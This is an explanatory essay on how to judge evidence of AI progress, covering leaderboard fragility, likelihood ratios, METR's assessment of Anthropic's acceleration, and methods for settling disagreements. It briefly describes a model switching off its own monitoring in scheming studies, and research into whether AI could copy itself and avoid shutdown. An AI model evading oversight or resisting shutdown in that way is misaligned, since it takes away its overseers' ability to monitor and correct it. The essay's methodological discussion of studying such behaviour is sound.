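Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two changed which model came first. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect. If a model has a 90% chance of winning a comparison, a loss pulls its rating down nine times as hard as a win pushes it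 up.

Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that some influential votes may have been misclicks or cast inattentively. Careful design seems to help. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the winner. They recommend that ranking sites ask voters how confident they are and filter out prompts that don't help distinguish models.

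The two-vote result is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. The top two models were also versions of GPT-4 released within a few months of each other, so their order mattered little to overall progress. Removing two votes could not have erased a gap of 220 points. Therefore, a new model taking first place is weak evidence of progress, but a large lead over older models is much better evidence that voters prefer its answers.

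Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that people could also manipulate rankings of this kind to favour a chosen model.

### A personal test that supports a claim about progress

A single user can avoid many of these problems with a small test:

1. Before trying the new model, choose at least 20 prompts from real work and write down what a good answer to each must do.
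2. Include an old frozen model, or save its answers in case the company retires it. Using the same old model in later tests also helps to reveal whether the user's own standards have risen.
3. Run every prompt several times on each model, since one answer may be unusually good or bad.
4. Ask a colleague to remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. The order matters, because in May 2026 Arena had to correct for a bias towards the left-hand answer in one type of vote.
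5. For each pair, record which answer is better and, separately, whether each is good enough to use.
6. Keep every prompt, answer and verdict, and report all the results, including the failures.

Repeated runs of one prompt make the verdict on that prompt more reliable, but they don't count as extra prompts. The user should therefore combine them into a single verdict before counting wins.

Suppose an accountant does this with 20 prompts and prefers the new model on 15 of them. If the two models were equally good, the new one would win at least 15 only about 2% of the time. With seven wins on ten prompts, the figure would be 17%, so the result could easily be luck.

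Even the larger test gives only a rough idea of how much better the new model is. Fifteen wins out of 20 is a 75% win rate, or about 190 points on the Elo-type scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%, or from less than 10 points to about 400. The accountant can reasonably claim that the new model is better at this kind of accounting work. To claim that progress has sped up, the accountant would need to test at least one more model from an earlier date and use far more prompts. To make a claim about office work in general, the accountant would need similar tests from people in other jobs.

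## How should pieces of qualitative evidence be ranked?

Evidence for a claim is strong if people would be unlikely to see it unless the claim were true. The likelihood ratio can measure this for a test or a demonstration as well as for another person's opinion. It is the fraction in this formula:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress has sped up over the past year, so the odds are 1 to 1. A company then presents a selected demonstration. Like the video of a model preparing accounts, it had a 90% chance of appearing if progress has sped up and a 60% chance if it has not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises the odds of a speed-up to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

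Suppose the observer instead sees the result of a test whose tasks and pass mark researchers fixed a year ago. The newest model had a 60% chance of passing if progress had sped up and 10% if it had not. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability that progress has sped up from 50% to about 86%.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of a speed-up than the test result, because the company could probably have produced the demonstration without one. Ranking the two only by how well they fit the claim would wrongly put the demonstration first, since a speed-up would produce it 90% of the time and the test result 60% of the time.

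A selected demonstration can be more informative when it is missing than when it appears. On the same figures, if the company wanted to impress people but showed no demonstration, the ratio is 10/40 and the probability falls from 50% to 20%. A failed test lowers the probability from 50% to 31%, because the ratio is 40/90.

An observer needs a starting probability to turn a likelihood ratio into a belief. One who began at 10% would move to 14% after the demonstration and to 40% after the passed test.

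Multiplying the ratios of two reports is correct only if each would be just as informative to someone who already knew the other. Suppose a model passes the fixed test and then another test drawn from the same collection of questions. If progress has not sped up, the most likely reason for the first pass is that the questions leaked into the training data, which would help with the second test as well. If a model that passed the first test has a 90% chance of passing the second when the claim is true and an 80% chance when it is false, the second pass has a ratio of only 90/80. The combined ratio is then 6.75, for a probability of 87%, whereas multiplying 6 by 6 would give 36, for a probability of 97%.

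### Four tests from political science

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, that they can't rerun. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test for such explanations, which researchers now use in a method called process tracing. Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing barely weakens it. A doubly decisive test strongly supports a claim that passes and rules out one that fails. The result of a straw-in-the-wind test is too weak to do either.

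Take the claim that a company's models are improving faster because AI now does much of its research. With invented probabilities and even odds at the start, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Possible evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Staff feel more productive | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
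| Hoop | Researchers use AI for much of their daily work | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | An AI working alone devised a training method behind much of the gain | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | Teams chosen at random to work without AI return to the old pace, and the others don't | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

The doubly decisive test would be expensive, and a company's researchers might refuse to take part, as many programmers did when METR asked them to work without AI. People judging AI progress therefore mostly have to rely on straw-in-the-wind and hoop tests.

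These tests need a definite claim, and "AI is progressing fast" is too vague. The same result can also pass different tests for different claims. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is conclusive evidence that an AI system can settle a central open problem, but only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that AI as a whole is improving faster than it did last year.

A historian also usually works with traces that people left for other reasons, whereas AI companies produce much of the evidence about their models and choose what to show. Google's *Hands-on with Gemini* video could have seemed like a smoking gun to a viewer who couldn't imagine a weaker system talking about hand gestures in real time. The video became a straw in the wind once that viewer learned that the model had been given still images and a hint.

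### Confidence in findings from interviews

Health researchers often combine interview studies to learn, for example, why patients stop taking a medicine. In 2015 Simon Lewin and colleagues published GRADE-CERQual, a method for deciding how much confidence to place in a combined finding. Reviewers start at high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns about any of four components.

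Suppose a reviewer concludes from 30 blog posts and two small interview studies that programmers correct newer AI models less often than older ones. *Methodological limitations* are a serious concern, because the bloggers chose which episodes to write about and kept no count of the rest. *Coherence* is how well the finding fits all the data. If several programmers reported more corrections on unfamiliar code, the reviewer would have to explain the exceptions or narrow the finding. *Adequacy of data* depends on the detail and quantity of the material, and 30 short posts may contain little of either. *Relevance* is how closely the people studied match the people the finding is about. If nearly all the writers build websites, the finding may not hold for programmers who work on medical devices. The reviewer would probably have low confidence in the finding.

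Lewin's group has also considered adding dissemination bias, the tendency of some findings to reach the public more easily than others. That addition would be essential for AI, since people share a model's successes more readily than its failures.

GRADE-CERQual fits some AI questions badly because it was designed for findings about what people experience. Good interviews with the developers in METR's 2025 trial could have justified high confidence that they felt faster with AI, though they were actually slower. The method also rates findings drawn from several studies, so it is of little use for judging a single demonstration. Findings about AI models can also be out of date within months, whereas a finding about a medicine may hold for decades.

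### Separate ratings for evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its report authors to rate evidence and agreement separately, under guidance that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010. Report authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

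In late 2024, the claim "AI has hit a wall" would have rated fairly high on agreement among news outlets but low on evidence, because so many articles relied on the same few reports. A single scale for how settled the matter seemed would have hidden this difference. The claim "AI became much better at software between August 2025 and February 2026" should rate high on both agreement and evidence, since time-horizon tests and larger practical tasks showed this improvement and forecasters who had expected less changed their minds. The claim that AI will replace a leading company's researchers in 2027 has limited evidence and low agreement.

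The IPCC scheme works less well when observers agree because they have seen the same launches, since their errors are then correlated and the agreement rating counts the same evidence twice. IPCC authors mostly assess published research that others can look up, and the scheme has no suitable category for a claim whose best evidence only a few people have been allowed to see. The IPCC also takes years over each assessment, and a rating of AI evidence that took that long would describe models no longer in use.

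### Anecdotes without controls

In all three schemes, someone has to estimate how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. A control condition, such as a trial of the same task with one thing changed, lets researchers measure this frequency.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes what can go wrong without controls. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

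The trainers of Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, famously reported that she signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have combined the signs to name a new animal, which would have been a striking use of language, or she might have named the water and the bird separately. To find out, researchers would have needed to know how often she put unrelated signs together and what she signed when she saw a swan on land. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had tried to teach sign language to another chimpanzee, Nim, later studied video recordings of the attempt. He found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

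Stories about AI need similar controls. If a model switches off its monitoring after being told to achieve a goal no matter what, researchers should check how often it does so without that instruction. If it switches off monitoring just as often when the monitoring has nothing to do with the goal, it may just tend to change settings.

Anecdotes can't establish how common anything is, but they are still a good source of hypotheses to test. Users' complaints that AI models were getting "dumber" were poor evidence of decline, but they raised a question that researchers later answered with votes on frozen models, which showed that people had become pickier.

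### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic has used its employees' impressions as evidence in a formal safety argument. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this argument partly on a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6.

In a May 2026 review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had asked too few people, framed the questions poorly and offered too few answer options. It had also counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of the results. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

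Small samples are especially weak evidence that something is absent. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. Even if 14% of the staff would say yes, a random sample of 20 would all say no about 5% of the time. And the few who would say yes may be those who have found the best ways to use the model.

The wording of a claim also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. On a straightforward reading, the model would be as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely. But an employee who meant only that coding had become four times as fast could also have reported a fourfold gain.

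METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite rejecting its argument. With only the original report, it would probably have disagreed, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The lack of public reports is a hoop test, because if a widely available model had automated a whole field, people would probably have noticed.

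METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR recommends a larger survey with finer answer options, along with evidence that would give earlier warning. It also points out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

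### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's later investigation of Anthropic combined almost every kind of evidence, from benchmark scores to emoji votes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though only on "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

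#### The index

The best evidence that outsiders can examine is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone can't show which is right.

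When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gain, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The estimate also depends on the period before the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 18 points a year, with a slow spell before October 2025, the recent gains would be a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

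A one-time jump can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another seven. Progress that year is almost 1.5 times the normal rate, but the next year the index rises by only 15 points again. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation much less plausible. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

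On balance, the index is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks sped up, and weak evidence about whether it doubled.

#### The cause

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 of the old rate and everything else adds 0.2. METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. At those two ends, the same 80% share implies that AI alone raises the pace to 1.24 or 2.6 times the old rate. The 80% is also a subjective estimate, so the true range is wider.

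METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, which removes an important rival explanation. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, so the public has not seen what Van Evera calls a smoking gun.

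In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist commented on the assessment and proposed another rival explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit from the same kind of training a year or so later.

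Both explanations predict that Anthropic's trend would become steeper, so the change itself does little to distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is near 1). The trend's shape after the change is more informative. A one-off benefit from new training methods should steepen the trend once, while AI that keeps getting better at research should keep steepening it. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change, although the data are sparse and noisy. METR's account is also consistent with a straight line, but only if AI's contribution grew about as fast as the other factors faded.

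#### What the staff said

Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Fifteen interviews at one company are weak evidence of the size of the effect, but they can help researchers decide what to measure.

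If AI speeds up research by making experiments easy to set up, researchers should be running more of them. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter compares this prediction with figures that OpenAI published in November about its own research. Researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July, and contributors were changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that this should count against METR's conclusion, unless OpenAI is using AI in a very different way. These figures are moderate evidence at best, because OpenAI is a different company and researchers could be choosing better experiments instead of running more.

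In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff also said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its earlier trial with developers is a good reason to do so.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argues that the figure is nevertheless close to what a doubling of overall progress would require. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, the contribution from better methods has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the pace of finding better methods depends equally on labour and on this computing power, then

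pace = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and tripling the pace without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

A wide range of results would have matched the staff's figure of 12 about as well as this one did. Under the same assumptions, and before allowing for harder ideas, a speed-up of 1.3 times would need about 2.6 times as much labour, and a speed-up of three times 25 times as much. The polls therefore do little to narrow METR's range.

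#### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, so the public has only METR's testimony about it. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

Testimony also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the witness would reach the same verdict if it were false. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, only access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A verdict is usually more credible when it goes against the witness's expectations.

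However, METR needs companies' permission to do this work, and it disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic could decline requests for data, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and its team did not all agree about the doubling.

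Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate its pace of progress. The company was about to sell shares, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down, and its safety policy attaches consequences to AI doubling the pace. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. "Not yet 2" was true of that number, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had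 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason to keep them secret, but the conclusion is still hard to check without them.

| Evidence | What it supports | Where judgement enters | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index growth of 1.9 times | Faster progress at Anthropic on gradable tasks | Baseline, choice of models, assumed difficulty of tasks | Fairly strong for a speed-up, weak for its size |
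| Index growth of 1.4 times with all developers | A smaller speed-up | Whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low | Moderate |
| METR's overall estimate of about 2 times | A doubling on gradable tasks | Weighing redacted evidence with several plausible readings | Moderate, as testimony |
| AI's share of about 80% | AI as the main cause today | Estimating what would have happened without AI | Weak |
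| About fifteen interviews | Ways in which AI could speed up research | Whom to interview and believe | Weak, but useful for choosing tests |
| Staff polls of about 12 times | Staff feel much faster | What "faster" means to each voter | Very weak |

None of this evidence shows that AI's overall capability is improving twice as fast, because METR considers the link between gradable tasks and broader ability uncertain. Chan and Huamani nevertheless open their article by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, and they mention the kind of task only later.

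The assessment had a large effect on people who follow AI closely. Lifland and colleagues had used a model to forecast how much AI would be speeding up progress by November 2026. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times, which is what they think METR's estimates imply. Suppose METR would have reported such a result 70% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false. That likelihood ratio of 4.7 would raise 4% only to about 16%. To change their minds as much as they did, the forecasters had to trust METR far more than these numbers assume, have other evidence, or doubt their own model, and they did begin looking for reasons the model had been wrong.

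Lifland and his colleagues, Cotra and the news agencies all rely on METR's estimate, so they don't count as separate sources for the doubling.

### A ranked checklist

These questions help compare two pieces of evidence about AI progress. They are ordered roughly by how much a bad answer should reduce confidence when the evidence offered is a success, as it usually is.

1. Does anyone know the denominator? This matters for every claim except that AI can do something at least once.

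2. Did someone fix the test in advance? A company that picks the task, the pass mark or the period of comparison after seeing the results can usually find a combination that looks good. Choosing the tasks first, as Bloom did with his 68 Erdős problems, prevents this.

3. Have outsiders checked the result? A proof in Lean or published data that others have reanalysed deserves more trust than a private result. An outside group that has seen secret evidence comes somewhere in between, and how high depends on its record and on how freely it could choose what to examine.

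4. Is there a comparison with an older model? Without one, a result shows a level and not a rate. For a claim that progress has sped up, even two models are too few, because an observer needs at least two intervals to compare.

5. How much does the result say about overall progress? This question comes higher on the list, or even first, if the claim is very broad, because a perfect test of one skill may reveal almost nothing about the others.

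6. What does the source gain if people believe it? Incentives come last because they matter mainly when the other answers are missing. A company's interest in a flattering result makes little difference to a proof that anyone can check, but a great deal to a video that nobody can reproduce. They can also favour understatement, as when a company's own rules impose duties on it once progress passes a certain speed.

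## How can people who read the evidence differently argue in good faith?

Two people can accept the same evidence about AI and draw opposite conclusions from it. Researchers at the leading AI companies now use AI throughout their work. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who take this as a sign that AI will soon do all of that research, and others who consider it a mundane extension of the software researchers already had. Both groups expected researchers to use AI more, so more such evidence won't settle their disagreement. They first need to find a question on which their expectations differ.

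### Rough consensus in internet engineering

The phrase "rough consensus" is best known from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers who write technical standards for the internet. The group has no formal membership, so nobody could say who would get a vote. In 1992 Dave Clark, one of its leading figures, said the group believed in "rough consensus and running code".

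Resnick (2014) argues in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282) that a group has rough consensus only when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. This is a stricter standard than most people loosely sharing a view. Resnick recommends that the chair ask who can't live with choice A, and why, because this brings out the serious problems. If the chair asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?", someone will always prefer something else. If an objection reveals a real fault, the group can change its plan. If the group decides the fault isn't worth fixing, the chair can go ahead but must explain the reason to the objector, who can appeal.

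A head count cannot establish rough consensus, because objections have to be answered. Suppose 100 engineers approve a new protocol, and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. Resnick also describes the opposite case, in which a handful of experts have answered a colleague's objection and the colleague then recruits 100 people to repeat it. If none of them can add a reason, the chair may still declare rough consensus. An objection still stands if the objector is too tired to continue or has traded it for a concession on something else.

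This was partly an ideal. Under older IETF guidelines, the group's "dominant view" was supposed to prevail, and Resnick acknowledged the difference. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) criticized an earlier draft for offering "fundamental enhancements to existing IETF practice" rather than a clarification.

Resnick's rule about numbers applies well to factual questions, because 100 people who repeat an opinion without reasons add no evidence for it. His rule about accommodation doesn't apply well to them, because it suits choices between imperfect options. Engineers can sensibly choose a protocol with a known fault if the alternatives are worse, but convenience doesn't make a claim that AI progress has doubled more likely to be true. People who accept that an objection to the claim is sound should become less confident in the claim.

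Engineers can build a protocol and run the code to see whether two computers communicate, but there is no such test for overall AI progress. The closest substitute is a resolution criterion, a statement made in advance of what observation would decide a narrower question. Engineers also have to choose a design eventually, whereas a person judging AI progress can remain 60% confident in a claim.

### Double crux

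The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method called double crux for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. A double crux is a belief that one of them holds and the other doesn't, and whichever of them is wrong about it would change sides on the main question.

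Suppose Maya thinks that AI will be able to do most of an accountant's work by 2030, and Tom disagrees.

1. They define the claim. They agree that "most" means tasks that now fill at least half of an accountant's working hours.
2. Each lists their reasons and asks, "If this were false, would I change my mind?" Maya lists AI's high scores in accountancy exams, but realises that she would hold the same view without them, so they aren't a crux.
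3. They compare their remaining reasons. Maya expects AI to notice when a client's records are wrong without anyone telling it to look. Tom doubts this, and both say that the answer would change their minds.
4. They look for evidence about that belief. For example, they could hide errors in old accounts and see how many a model finds. If the question is still too broad, they repeat the process on it.

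Maya and Tom can now stop arguing about exam scores, which neither of them relied on. But many people base a view on a dozen small considerations, none of which would change their mind alone. People can also be wrong about what would persuade them.

### The 2024 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together. They agree on a question, state beforehand which results would change their views, collect the evidence and publish the outcome along with any disagreement that remains.

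The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

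| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes may have had little to do with the debate, since many participants did not attribute them to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

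The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts, but the ones they found explained little of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without a demonstration. But the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Otherwise, the two groups mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group prioritised research on making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics prioritised lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

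Even a good crux may not bring people together. Suppose a concerned participant thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 26% if it does and 11% if it doesn't. Their overall risk estimate is then 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 11% = 20%. A sceptic gives the same finding a 20% chance and would put the risk at 0.4% with it and 0.05% without it, for an overall estimate of 0.12%. If METR does find the abilities, both become more worried, and the gap between their estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 26, although the ratio between them shrinks from 167-fold to 65-fold.

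The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, such as extinction or a major fall in population. Part of their dispute was therefore about timing. Only 22 people took part, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so other people might be easier to persuade.

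### The image-generation bet

Two people who disagree can bet on an event without either persuading the other. Suppose one thinks the event is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely. If the first pays the second $55 for a promise of $100 if the event happens, each expects to gain $25 on average. They only need to agree on what counts as the event, when to check and who decides.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how hard the first of these can be. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which could draw a red sphere and a blue cube but often put them in the wrong places. Alexander expected such problems to disappear within months. A commenter called Vitor thought solving them would require a real understanding of the world, and the two bet $100 on what the best image model available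 on 1 June 2025 could do.

They chose five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The model would draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten had the scene "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

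That September, Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. He counted the llama, the basketball and a cat in a top hat as correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his company's professional evaluators to judge the images. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the farmer didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

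| Model and date | Who graded it | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

In September 2022, everyone in the dispute had seen the same pictures but disagreed about the bet's rule. "Correct in every particular" seemed exact, but it didn't settle how red a basketball must be. Even in late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found most of that model's pictures convincing but cautioned that a strict grader might still reject the ball's colour. Gwern allowed for the picture's yellow tint when he accepted the final ball as red. Alexander and Vitor could have avoided much of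 this disagreement by grading a few existing pictures together before they bet. Their fixed date and named judge let them finish the bet despite the vague wording.

The rule was also lenient in one respect. A model that drew each scene correctly only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten pictures (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. So a win would not have shown that the model was reliable. GPT-4o did better than the bet required by producing all five scenes on the first try.

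Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o failed on a more complicated prompt with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper. The bet showed that Alexander was right about the five scenes and the date, but it didn't settle what "real understanding" is, because he and Vitor had never agreed on a test for that.

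### Are time horizons 33 times too long?

When Naam compared the same models, extrapolations from METR's time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. When he instead used 26.7 hours, an estimate for the best model available on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The gap is large either way, but the choice of model makes it about four times as wide.

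The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its researchers' use of AI agents, their experiments and their code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help. We can convert those shares into rough time horizons by taking a typical length for each group of tasks (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and applying METR's curve:

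| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours, share completed | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours, share completed | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. But the same data suggest a doubling time of about five months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they come from extending a curve through two points that are both below 50%. Still, someone who cares about occasional success and someone who needs reliability could honestly disagree about how fast OpenAI's agents are improving.

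Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) supports Naam's general view. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, and said that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. OpenAI likewise described humans as "still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Naam's essay lists three objections that could shrink the gap: Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some tasks may be impossible. The first matters because his extrapolations convert a model's score on the index into a time horizon, so any error in the conversion affects the ratio.

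The second is hard to check. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and METR had to omit most of the evidence it found most informative about the company. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on the public index than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so a 33-fold difference would require Anthropic to have much better internal models, or much better ways of using them.

Impossible tasks would especially distort the 80% figure. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, for example because the idea behind them is wrong, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR largely avoids this problem by using tasks that people have completed.

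The companies and METR may also be counting different people's hours. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less time. In METR's original time-horizon study, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates are for experienced staff, adjusting for this could reduce the factor of 33 to between about two and seven. A real gap would remain, but it wouldn't justify calling METR's charts wrong.

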